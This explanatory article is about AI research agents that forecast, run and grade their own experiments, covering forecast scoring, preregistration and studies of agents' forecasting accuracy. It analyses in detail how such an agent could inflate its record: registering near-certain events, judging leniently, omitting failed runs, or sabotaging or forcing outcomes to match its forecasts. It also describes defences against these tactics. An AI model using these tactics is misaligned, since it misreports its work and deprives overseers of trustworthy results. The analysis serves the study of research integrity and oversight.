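# When AI research agents grade their own forecasts and experimental claims

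## How an AI research agent predicts, runs and judges an experiment

An AI research agent is a system, built around a large language model, that proposes experiments, runs them and reports the results with little human direction. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, apply the term more broadly, to any system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The most extensive systems, called "AI scientists", go from an idea to a finished manuscript.

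Some agents also predict how an experiment will turn out and then judge whether the prediction came true. A good score can then come from good predictions or from lenient grading, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

AI laboratories already give agents a good deal of their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September statement, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. By October, agents were finishing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23%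 in March, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), though OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

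Models graded some of this work. To get the success rates in its September statement, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts tasks into successes and failures. IT之家 reported that at Anthropic, Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

### Six steps from a proposal to a claim

In an invented example, an agent must improve a small language model that solves school mathematics problems. The current training recipe produces a model that answers 61% of a test set correctly.

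The loop begins with a **proposal**. The agent suggests showing the model its training problems from easiest to hardest. Because the proposer picks the question, an agent whose forecasts will be scored can pick questions whose answers are nearly known.

The next step is the **registration**, a dated record of what the experiment will test and what the agent expects, fixed before anything runs. In this example, the agent commits to training five models under each recipe, with five different random seeds (the numbers that set the initial weights and other chance elements), and comparing accuracy on the same 1,000 test problems. The registered event is a mean gain of at least 2 percentage points. Whoever writes the registration chooses both the statistic and the threshold. If the agent writes only that accuracy "will improve", it can choose the details after seeing the results.

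The agent then makes its **forecast**, an 80% probability that the registered event will occur. Because the agent will also run and judge the experiment, it is partly predicting its own conduct. It may also have quietly tried the change before registering it, in which case the 80% is closer to a report of a result it has already seen than to a prediction.

**Execution** involves many small judgments. The executor, the agent or program that carries out the experiment, fixes bugs, restarts crashed runs and decides when the code is good enough. An executor that knows the forecast may look for a bug when the gain falls short of the forecast but not when it meets it. The result can then be too high even if every fix is correct.

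Suppose the five gains are 2.4, 1.9, 2.2, 0.3 and 2.1 points. Their mean is 1.78, so the **verdict** should be that the event did not occur. But the judge (the person, program or language model that reaches the verdict) notices that training was briefly unstable in the fourth run and excludes that run as defective. The mean of the other four is 2.15, which changes the verdict to say that the event occurred. The exclusion might be right, but the registration had no rule for defective runs, and an agent judging its own forecast has little reason to look for the same fault in the four runs that went well.

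The last step is the **written claim**. The agent writes that ordering problems by difficulty improves mathematical reasoning, although its evidence is a gain on one test set for one small model. As the author, the agent decides how far to generalize from that result. If it controls every step, it can also leave out the other recipes it tried that week.

Kanke (2026) ran this loop in *rTaste*. Six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, each with a registered event and a probability. A separate executor implemented each experiment, a rerun on a new machine settled whether the event had occurred, and three other model sessions audited the work. The verdict on the event often differed from the verdict on the hypothesis. On one paper, four sets of proposals tested the same idea, and all three reviewers read all four results as support for it. But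 the event occurred only for the three sets that put the threshold at 5 percentage points, and not for the one that put it at 8. Across the study, reviewers found the evidence inconclusive for 20% of the sound experiments whose event occurred, and informative for half of those whose event did not. Whether a prediction came true and whether the claim is supported are therefore separate questions, and an agent can get either one wrong.

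### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A set of forecasts is scored by the average, and lower is better. In the example, the agent said 0.8 and the event did not occur, so the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the event had occurred, the score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Discarding the fourth run cuts the score by a factor of sixteen without changing the agent's ability to forecast.

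With correct verdicts the Brier score has a useful property. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance, so overstating or understating it raises the score on average. The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends only on the question. Even a forecaster who always states the true chance will average 0.25 on events as uncertain as a coin toss, and about 0.05 on events with a 95% chance. Brier scores on different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, and someone who controls the questions can distort the score.

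Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated agent gives events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen. A single experiment cannot show whether an agent is well calibrated. If an agent gives 80% to each of 50 events and only 31 occur (62%), it looks overconfident.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. An agent that always states the base rate, the frequency with which events of a given kind occur, will be roughly calibrated even if it has no information about any particular experiment. The base rate is therefore a natural minimum standard. In Kanke's study, about 37% of the registered events occurred. A forecaster that gave every experiment the event rate from the other papers would have had a Brier score of 0.240. The agents did better, scoring 0.192, so their forecasts contained some information about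 individual experiments, though not a great deal. The comparison is useful because the agents did not decide which events had occurred.

### Why scientists began to register their predictions

Human researchers were using preregistration long before AI agents ran experiments. It means committing publicly to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. Clinical trials adopted it early, and psychology and related fields followed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes the evidence that prompted them to do so. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and their effects were about half as large.

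Researchers had many defensible choices about which participants to exclude, when to stop collecting data and which outcome to report, and they often made those choices after seeing the data. This was a more important explanation than outright fraud. P-hacking is trying analyses until one reaches significance. HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known") is presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as though it had come first. Preregistration makes both easier to catch because readers can compare the paper with the original plan.

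With registered reports, a journal goes a step further by reviewing the plan and deciding on publication before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary hypothesis-testing papers. The hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They suggest that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap. However, researchers choose the format themselves and may use it for riskier hypotheses, so distortion may not explain all 52 points. Even so, it is hard to believe that honest guesses about human behaviour would be right 96% of the time.

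The temptation is greater when experiments are quick and cheap. Recruiting more human participants takes months and money, whereas Vaccaro points out that another run with an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the model, the wording and how outliers were handled, a researcher could have reported that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the opposite effect.

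Vaccaro's argument is about studies that treat language models as experimental subjects. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks leave researchers fewer choices, because the test set and the metric are fixed. The training-recipe experiment falls between the two, since its test set is fixed but its seeds and exclusions are not. An agent that also picks its own test set loses most of the protection that a fixed benchmark gives. Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers would disclose their pilot runs, state exclusion rules in advance and, where a language model scores the answers, name its version and fix its prompt. A one-line exclusion rule for unstable runs would have settled how to treat the fourth run before it happened.

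Somebody other than the agent has to hold the registration, though, because otherwise the agent could revise it. Somebody also has to compare it with what happened.

### Error, bias and interest

If the judge wrongly reports that the registered event occurred, the error could have three different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

A judge that isn't capable enough can make errors, such as comparing the new recipe with an outdated baseline or missing a bug in the evaluation code. These errors can turn true successes into failures, or true failures into successes. Ding and colleagues give an early example from ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably separate correct outcomes from flawed ones. A more capable judge helps, as do a rerun and additional judges who make different mistakes. If the event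 is a number passing a threshold, a few lines of code can do the comparison. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) makes the model's opinion unnecessary, but most experimental claims have no such checker.

A model may be biased towards its own work in two ways. Self-preference bias means rating its own outputs above their quality, compared with other models' outputs. Self-attribution bias means rating the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Greater skill does not necessarily remove either bias, and a vote among five copies of the model will not cancel a bias that all five share. A fresh instance, meaning a new session that has not seen the earlier work or reasoning, should help with self-attribution bias. It has the same preferences as the original session, so a different model is needed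 to address self-preference bias.

A judge can also have an interest in the verdict, because its reward, selection or next task depends on it. If developers train an agent on its own verdicts, or keep whichever version reports the most successes, lenient judging will spread even if nothing in the model resembles a wish to cheat. Hiding the author's name does little about this, because a "yes" is rewarded no matter whose work it is. Developers can remove the incentive by rewarding the judge for agreeing with a later, more careful check, or by basing the reward on a held-out test, which the agent neither sees nor receives scores from while it works.

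An agent's bias towards its own idea and its interest in a good forecast score can favour opposite verdicts. If it forecasts a 10% chance of success instead of 80%, the bias still inclines it to say that the idea worked. But its interest in a good Brier score (lower is better) inclines it to say that the idea failed, since that verdict scores 0.01 and the alternative 0.81. An evaluator who looks only for excessive optimism would miss the second case.

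Accountants guard against this kind of conflict through separation of duties, which means that no one can both take an action and approve it. The clerk who orders goods, for example, does not also approve the invoice. In the training experiment, one party would register the experiment and forecast its outcome, another would train the models, and someone with no stake in the forecast would read the result.

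Published research systems seldom release enough for an outsider to judge their experiments. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Nine ran a closed loop from idea to result. Seven of those used a mechanical rerun as their check, and another used a check that its developers vouched for but nobody outside had confirmed. The only one with an externally validated check inside its loop predates language-model agents. The survey's raters agreed less often about autonomy than about what each system had released, so the figures on code and seeds are more reliable.

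## How control of the question, the result or the verdict distorts a forecast score

A Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster controls nothing but the forecast. Under that condition, the expected loss, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), is lowest when the agent's report *p* equals its belief *q*. An agent that believes, rightly or wrongly, that an event has a 60% chance expects a loss of 0.24 if it reports 60%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.28 if it reports 80%.

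A scoring rule is strictly proper when an honest report has a better expected score than any other. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers train large language models on a version of the logarithmic score.

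Most of the theory of forecast scoring assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956, requiring that neither the forecaster nor the person who wants the forecast can influence the event (quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, 2025). The argument that scoring rewards honest forecasts also assumes that someone else picked the question and recorded the outcome correctly. A research agent that picks the question, runs the experiment and records the outcome can violate all of these assumptions.

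### Choosing the question

An honest forecaster receives a small average penalty on events with probabilities near 0% or 100%, so an agent can cut its average score by four-fifths just by registering events that are 95% likely instead of 50% likely.

An agent can lower its expected loss without changing the experiment. Suppose it expects its new training recipe to gain about 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If it registers the event "at least 2 points", the chance is 50%. If it registers "at least 0.5 points" instead, the chance is about 95%. Its expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, even though it knows no more about the recipe than before.

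A partial remedy is the skill score, which compares the agent's Brier score *B* with the score *B*₀ of a forecaster that always states the base rate:

skill = 1 − *B*/*B*₀.

A skill score of 0 means the agent did no better than a forecaster who always gives the base rate, and 1 means its forecasts were perfect. If all the agent's events have a 95% chance of happening, the agent and the base-rate forecaster both have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, so the agent's skill is 0. The agents in Kanke's study had a skill of 0.20.

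An agent that controls the questions can also inflate its skill score. If it registers fifty near-certain successes and fifty near-certain failures, the base rate is 50%, and a forecaster who always predicts the base rate scores 0.25. An agent that says 95% for the first group and 5% for the second scores 0.0475 on average if those probabilities are accurate. Its skill is then 0.81, although it may have told nobody anything new. Comparing forecasters on the same questions is safer, because a second forecaster would also find the easy questions easy and the apparent advantage would disappear.

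An agent can also influence the choice of question by giving bad advice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which a decision-maker wants to take whichever of two actions is more likely to succeed. The first has a 50% chance and the second 25%. If the agent reports both honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the first, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.1875. The false report adds nothing to the agent's loss because the decision-maker never tries the first action. The original example uses the logarithmic score, with the same result.

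Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem has no general solution with a single forecaster if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson solves it by using at least two forecasters and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A switch to a more predictable experiment then helps all the forecasters equally, so none of them gains from causing it. The proof assumes that the forecasters all know the true probabilities, which real research agents won't, and that the decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each action.

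Another approach, which Hudson attributes to Chen and colleagues (2011), is to choose an action at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action. This objection seems weaker for small machine-learning experiments, since occasionally running an unpromising one wastes only some computing time.

### Controlling the verdict

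Take an overconfident agent that gives 80% to each of 100 events whose true chance is 60%. On average 60 events occur, at a loss of 0.04 each, and 40 do not, at a loss of 0.64 each. The Brier score is 0.28. Now let the agent judge its own forecasts and record half of the misses as hits. The record has 80 hits and 20 misses, and the score falls to

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

The agent now looks perfectly calibrated, since it said 80% and 80% of its forecasts were recorded as hits. It also beats an honest forecaster, who would have said 60% and scored 0.24 on correct verdicts.

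The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards the agent for predicting the judge's verdict rather than the actual outcome. If the true chance of a hit is 60% and the agent knows that the judge turns half of all misses into hits, its best forecast is 80%. If the judge will call everything a hit, the agent should always forecast 100%, which earns a perfect score of zero.

Rechecking the experiments will probably reveal the problem, though no calibration check on the record will. A quarter of the 80 recorded hits are false, so an outsider who rechecks ten of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false hit, assuming the outsider has the logs and can tell a hit from a miss.

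### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Self-grading can inflate a record without any intent to deceive if the wording of the predictions is open to interpretation. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made many predictions for 2009 in the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of them, marking 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two categories total 127, or 86%.

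Outside graders disagreed. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the predictions into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them. Nine volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated only 30% true or weakly true.

The number of predictions also depended on who was counting. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives another of Kurzweil's self-assessments of the same book, in which he counted 108 predictions and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94%.

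Different standards for lateness explain little of the 44-point gap between Kurzweil's 86% self-grade and the volunteers' 42%. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions likely to come true within a year or two, and without that category his self-grade is still 78%. The volunteers were also lenient about dates, because Armstrong told them to accept anything true by 2011.

Splitting the predictions more finely could explain some of the gap. If the 172 statements are Kurzweil's 147 predictions cut into smaller pieces, and all 25 extra pieces were false, then 115 correct predictions would be 67% of the total. If every statement the nine volunteers couldn't decide were counted as true, their figure would rise to 54%. These extreme assumptions were all chosen to narrow the gap, and they still leave 13 points. The remainder must come from how people interpreted the wording or what they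 believed about the technology of the time.

The predictions were worded loosely enough for Kurzweil to interpret them broadly when he graded them. The book predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil graded this correct, partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets, and argued that "personal computer" should not mean only what shops sell under that name. He also graded correct the prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, counting cameras and MP3 players as computers. He called the prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies essentially correct, after counting the printer on a desk and noting that processors with several cores would soon push the number past twelve.

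Kurzweil chose these readings after seeing what had happened, and each turned a doubtful case into a hit, though none is absurd. Armstrong, by contrast, in a companion post also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, told volunteer graders to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a word such as "routinely", and not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt.

Differences in standards, in this broad sense, could account for nearly the whole gap. Kurzweil could still be biased, because a biased grader may well choose generous standards. To separate bias from differences in standards, someone would have to give Kurzweil's definitions to outside graders, which Armstrong's exercise did not do. The outside grades were imperfect too. The Youtopia group had nearly the same instructions as the nine volunteers but came out 12 points lower, though its members could choose which predictions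 to grade. One reader suggested that the graders might not have known how widespread some technologies were.

Kurzweil attached no probabilities to these predictions. If a forecaster had given each of them 86%, the Brier score would have been 0.12 using Kurzweil's verdicts and 0.44 using the nine volunteers' verdicts, with undecided statements counted as misses. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

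### Dropping failed registrations

An agent can get the same benefit from selective reporting as from a lenient judge, even if every verdict is correct. Suppose the overconfident agent again registers forecasts of 80% for 100 events, and 60 occur. It reports all 60 hits but only 15 of the 40 misses, and omits the other 25 experiments as crashed, superseded or not worth writing up. The published record has 75 forecasts and an 80% hit rate.

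| Record of 100 forecasts at 80% | Hits | Misses | Hit rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.28 |
| 20 misses recorded as hits | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 25 misses left out | 60 | 15 | 80% | 0.16 |

Somebody has to compare the list of registrations with the list of results, and the agent must not be able to delete from either. Rechecking the published results won't reveal the missing ones, because every published result is correct. Missing results also need a score. If each counts as the worse of its two possible outcomes, the 25 missing experiments score 0.64 each, the average returns to 0.28, and the agent has no reason to hide anything. This also penalizes experiments that really did crash, so the registration should define what counts as a crash and how many reruns the agent may have.

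### Influencing the experiment

An agent that runs its own experiment may be able to decide how it turns out. If it leaves the experiment alone, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*). If it forces the outcome and forecasts that outcome with certainty, its loss is zero plus whatever the interference costs. Call that cost *c*, in the same units as the score, and let it include the risk of getting caught. Interference pays when

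*p*(1 − *p*) > *c*.

With a penalty of 0.05, manipulation still improves the agent's net score for any event with a probability between about 5% and 95%. The gain is largest at 50%, so the incentive to manipulate is strongest in experiments whose results are hardest to predict, which are often the ones most worth running.

An agent's incentive to manipulate the result can grow after it registers a forecast. Suppose it has forecast an 80% chance of success and early runs suggest the experiment will fail. Turning that failure into a success cuts its loss from 0.64 to 0.04, a reduction of 0.60, whereas at the outset it could have expected a reduction of at most 0.25. After a 10% forecast, making an experiment fail that would have succeeded reduces the loss by 0.80. This should worry anyone who relies on such agents, because it is usually easy to make an experiment fail. A badly chosen learning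 rate is enough, and it looks like an honest mistake.

Economists and computer scientists have studied human versions of this problem. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2020) looks at crowdsourcing workers who forecast what they themselves will do. Any proper scoring rule works for events the workers can't control, such as tomorrow's weather, but when they forecast their own actions, the rule can induce what the paper's subtitle calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Employees at companies have traded contracts on questions such as whether a new factory will open by the end of the quarter, an example from *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007). Some of the people who know most about the factory can presumably also delay it.

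An employee who bets against a product launch can profit by wrecking it. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) characterised all the proper scoring rules that give forecasters no incentive to act against the interests of whoever asked for the forecast.

One such rule gives the forecaster a 1-point bonus if the launch succeeds and subtracts the Brier loss in either case. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so an honest report is still best. But even a forecaster who reported a 10% chance of success now prefers success, which scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, to failure, which scores −0.01.

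Shi and colleagues proved that a mechanism that never rewards sabotage has a higher worst-case cost than an ordinary one, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. This is presumably because everyone who could do damage needs a large enough stake in success.

The bonus creates a worse problem for research because it rewards fake successes. When the true chance of success is 60%, an agent that can force a success gains 0.24 under the plain Brier score, before costs, and 0.64 with the bonus. A company wants its product launched, but a laboratory should want to know whether the new recipe works, and rewarding "yes" gives the agent a stake in the answer.

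### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

A forecast can change the result even when nobody tampers. A performative prediction influences the event it is about, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run and readers withdraw their money. In a research system, this could happen if the executor reads the forecast and works harder on the experiments that look promising.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a forecast's influence on the event with a function *f*. If the forecaster reports *p*, the event has probability *f*(*p*). The forecaster knows this function, but the person asking for the forecast does not. A forecast is honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it.

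Suppose a forecast of 70% leads to a 70% chance of success, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2.5 points to the chance. The only honest forecast is 70%, with an expected loss of 0.21. If the agent says 80%, the chance rises to 72.5% and the expected loss is

(0.8 − 0.725)² + 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.205.

Overstating the chance slightly worsens the agent's score, but the score improves by more because the event has become less uncertain. Under these assumptions, the agent scores best by reporting 80%, which is 7.5 points too high.

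Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the forecast influences the outcome and the only honest forecast does not get the best score. This is true even when changing the forecast changes the outcome probabilities by a smaller amount. Under fairly mild smoothness assumptions, if the function from forecasts to outcome probabilities is drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

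They also proved limits on the error. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the best report misses the true probability by at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the example that is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the agent's error. The incentive to misreport is therefore weak when the influence is weak, but it isn't always negligible. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated influence functions, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution.

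A different scoring rule can partly fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that for two outcomes, if the strength of the influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rule makes the error arbitrarily small. However, the rewards for accuracy become very uneven. In their example, a human expert would earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half, and they proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A registered event usually has two outcomes, but a forecast of whether a recipe will help, hurt or make no difference has three.

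There may also be more than one honest forecast. In one model of a bank run, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would make that the true chance. The expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the two extremes score equally well and better than 60%, even though the bank's customers would care whether a run was likely.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) examines forecasts of yes-or-no events in a model that includes audits. Strictly proper scoring rules failed to deter manipulation in this model too, but a simple class of other scoring rules removed the incentive to manipulate.

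Developers can also change what the forecaster optimises. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a learning procedure will settle on an honest forecast if it adjusts the forecast while treating the outcome probabilities as given, and repeats this as those probabilities shift. In practice, this could mean training an agent on past experiments it could not affect. Hudson doubts that this is always enough, because a model trained only on historical data may still start to steer outcomes once it is deployed where it knows its forecasts matter.

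The easiest fix is to hide the forecast from whoever runs the experiment. The forecast then can't influence the result, so the limit on the error falls to zero. This is impossible when the same agent makes the forecast and runs the experiment.

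## How accurately research agents forecast their own experiments

The agents in Kanke's rTaste study chose their own questions but did not control the results or the verdicts, so the study is an unusually clean test of forecasting skill.

### The rTaste forecasts

Kanke picked seven papers on language processing that first appeared in August and September 2026, so that agents would find little follow-up work to copy. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Muse Spark 1.3. Luna and Muse Spark are the smaller models. Each model worked on each paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a lead. Single researchers and proposers could read the paper's code and search the literature but could not run anything, so they could not base their forecasts on trial runs.

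For each paper, an agent committed to five experiments, then gave each one a probability of passing and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. One provider refused a request, which left 415 experiments instead of 420.

The executor was a session of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. It saw the paper, its code and one registration, but not the forecast, the ranking or the name of the proposing model. It had one GPU for 45 minutes. Kanke deleted the executor's results before the rerun that settled each event. The rerun agreed with the executor's result about the event in 403 of 407 cases.

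Rerunning an experiment repeats any mistake in its code, so three auditors (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) checked whether each experiment followed its registration and produced valid evidence. By majority vote, they found 369 experiments sound. Kanke tested the auditors by having another model plant one defect in copies of ten experiments. The majority vote caught eight of the defects and flagged none of the originals. But the auditors agreed poorly about whether experiments had followed their registrations, so the label "sound" is less reliable than the label "the event occurred".

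Kanke also had each of the six models forecast the experiments in new sessions, to test whether the proposing agents knew more than an outsider. These outside forecasters saw only the paper and the registrations, not the code, the literature search or the agent's reasoning, and they did not know which model had proposed each experiment.

| Proposing model | Events that occurred | Agent's Brier score | Fresh instance of the same model | Always stating the event rate |
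|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.206 |

The last column is calculated from the event rates, which nobody knew in advance, so it is a slightly generous standard. GPT-6 Astra has the best score, partly because only a fifth of its events occurred. A forecaster who said 20% every time would have scored 0.160 on the same questions. GPT-6 Luna did about as well as if it had always said 50%. Four of the models gave probabilities that were too high compared with how often their events occurred, and the two Claude models gave probabilities that were too low.

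Across all the experiments, the agents scored 0.192 overall, slightly better than fresh instances of the same models (difference −0.006, 95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.009). Reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably improve the agents' forecasts.

The interval does not rule out a useful advantage from private knowledge. The agents beat the base rate by 0.048, and at the favourable end of the interval, private knowledge would account for 0.021 of that, or a little under half. The design also makes private knowledge hard to detect. The team lead made the team's forecasts but had no tools, so in about half the cases the forecaster's only extra information was its colleagues' drafts and a critique. Kanke also points out that each registration had to be complete enough for a separate executor, so agents had to write down much of what they knew.

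Using a more capable forecaster improved forecasts more than using a better-informed one. Claude Opus 5.5, in a new session, scored 0.170 on GPT-6 Luna's experiments, far better than Luna's own 0.251. Averaging the six outside forecasts gave a score of 0.179 over the whole study, and GPT-6 Astra's outside forecasts alone did equally well.

The rankings followed a similar pattern. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent wrote first matched the auditors' top choice about as often, and so did the first choice of a fresh instance.

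Kanke had no human forecasters for comparison, and models made all the judgments of soundness, novelty and value. Each combination of model, paper and working arrangement ran only once. Seven papers is a small sample, and all the experiments had to fit on one GPU, so the result may not hold for larger projects.

### Why a missed threshold is not a failed experiment

The events that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol registered occurred in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two GPT models usually set stricter tests, so their lower rate doesn't mean they had worse ideas.

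In 122 of their 140 registrations, Astra and Sol required one end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold. The other models nearly always compared the threshold with the estimate itself. If an experiment finds a gain of 2.4 points with an interval from 1.1 to 3.7, it passes a simple threshold of 2 points but fails if the lower end has to exceed 2. In sound experiments across all six models, the registered event occurred 45% of the time when it used a simple threshold and 22% of the time when it used a confidence bound. Astra and Sol also proposed most of the ideas that reviewers considered less obvious, which may have lowered their pass rate further.

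The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of test. The four similar experiments in which thresholds of 5 points were met and one of 8 points was missed all tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm during text generation than random errors of the same size. A difference of 6 points would support that hypothesis in every case, but it would count as a success for an agent that set the threshold at 5 and a failure for one that set it at 8.

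A registered event can fail to occur because the effect is real but smaller than the agent hoped, or because a well-run experiment shows that there is no effect, and the researcher learns something either way. Of the 369 sound experiments, 234 missed their thresholds. Half of those 234 were informative, and most of the informative ones gave evidence against the hypothesis. A laboratory that kept only passing experiments would discard roughly half of its informative results.

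An agent can therefore get a high success rate by setting easy thresholds. The forecast score doesn't have this weakness in the same form, because an agent that expects to miss a strict threshold can predict the miss and score well, roughly as GPT-6 Astra did.

### Predicting the size of a result

Yes-or-no events don't capture how large an effect was. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict the actual score. They collected 288 ideas for changing the programs in eight past machine-learning competitions and could use 269 of them. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and implemented the ideas, with instructions to improve the score in half the cases and worsen it in the other half. Each forecaster then saw the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the exact code change.

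Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an *R*² of 0.49, meaning its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.41, GPT-6 Astra 0.38, GLM-5.3 0.18 and Kimi K3 0.13. The models were better at direction, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for between 69% and 82% of the ideas.

Opus 5.5's forecasts are accurate enough to be useful. Bansal and colleagues use a simple statistical model to estimate that the idea it ranks highest would improve on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best available idea would.

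They also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. On average, Opus 5.5 predicted about 61% of the actual change in a score, and Kimi K3 about 21%. But any imperfect forecaster will underestimate large changes, because they are partly due to luck that nobody could foresee. An ideal forecaster with an *R*² of 0.49 would predict 49% of the actual change on average, so Opus 5.5 predicted larger changes than it should have.

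The average actual change for a given prediction is a more useful measure. Dividing *R*² by the slope gives it as a fraction of the predicted change, which is about 0.80 for Opus 5.5 (0.49/0.61) and 0.62 for Kimi K3 (0.13/0.21). On average, the actual changes were therefore about 20% smaller than Opus 5.5 predicted and about 40% smaller than Kimi K3 predicted, so someone using these forecasts to choose experiments should shrink them.

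Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas. Models' predictions for their own ideas were 0.01 standard deviations higher than other forecasters' predictions, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.08. Which model wrote the code also made little difference. When Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 pairs of results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. If another agent's code usually gives nearly the same result, knowing its own way of coding can't help an agent's forecasts much.

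### Overconfidence about finishing a task

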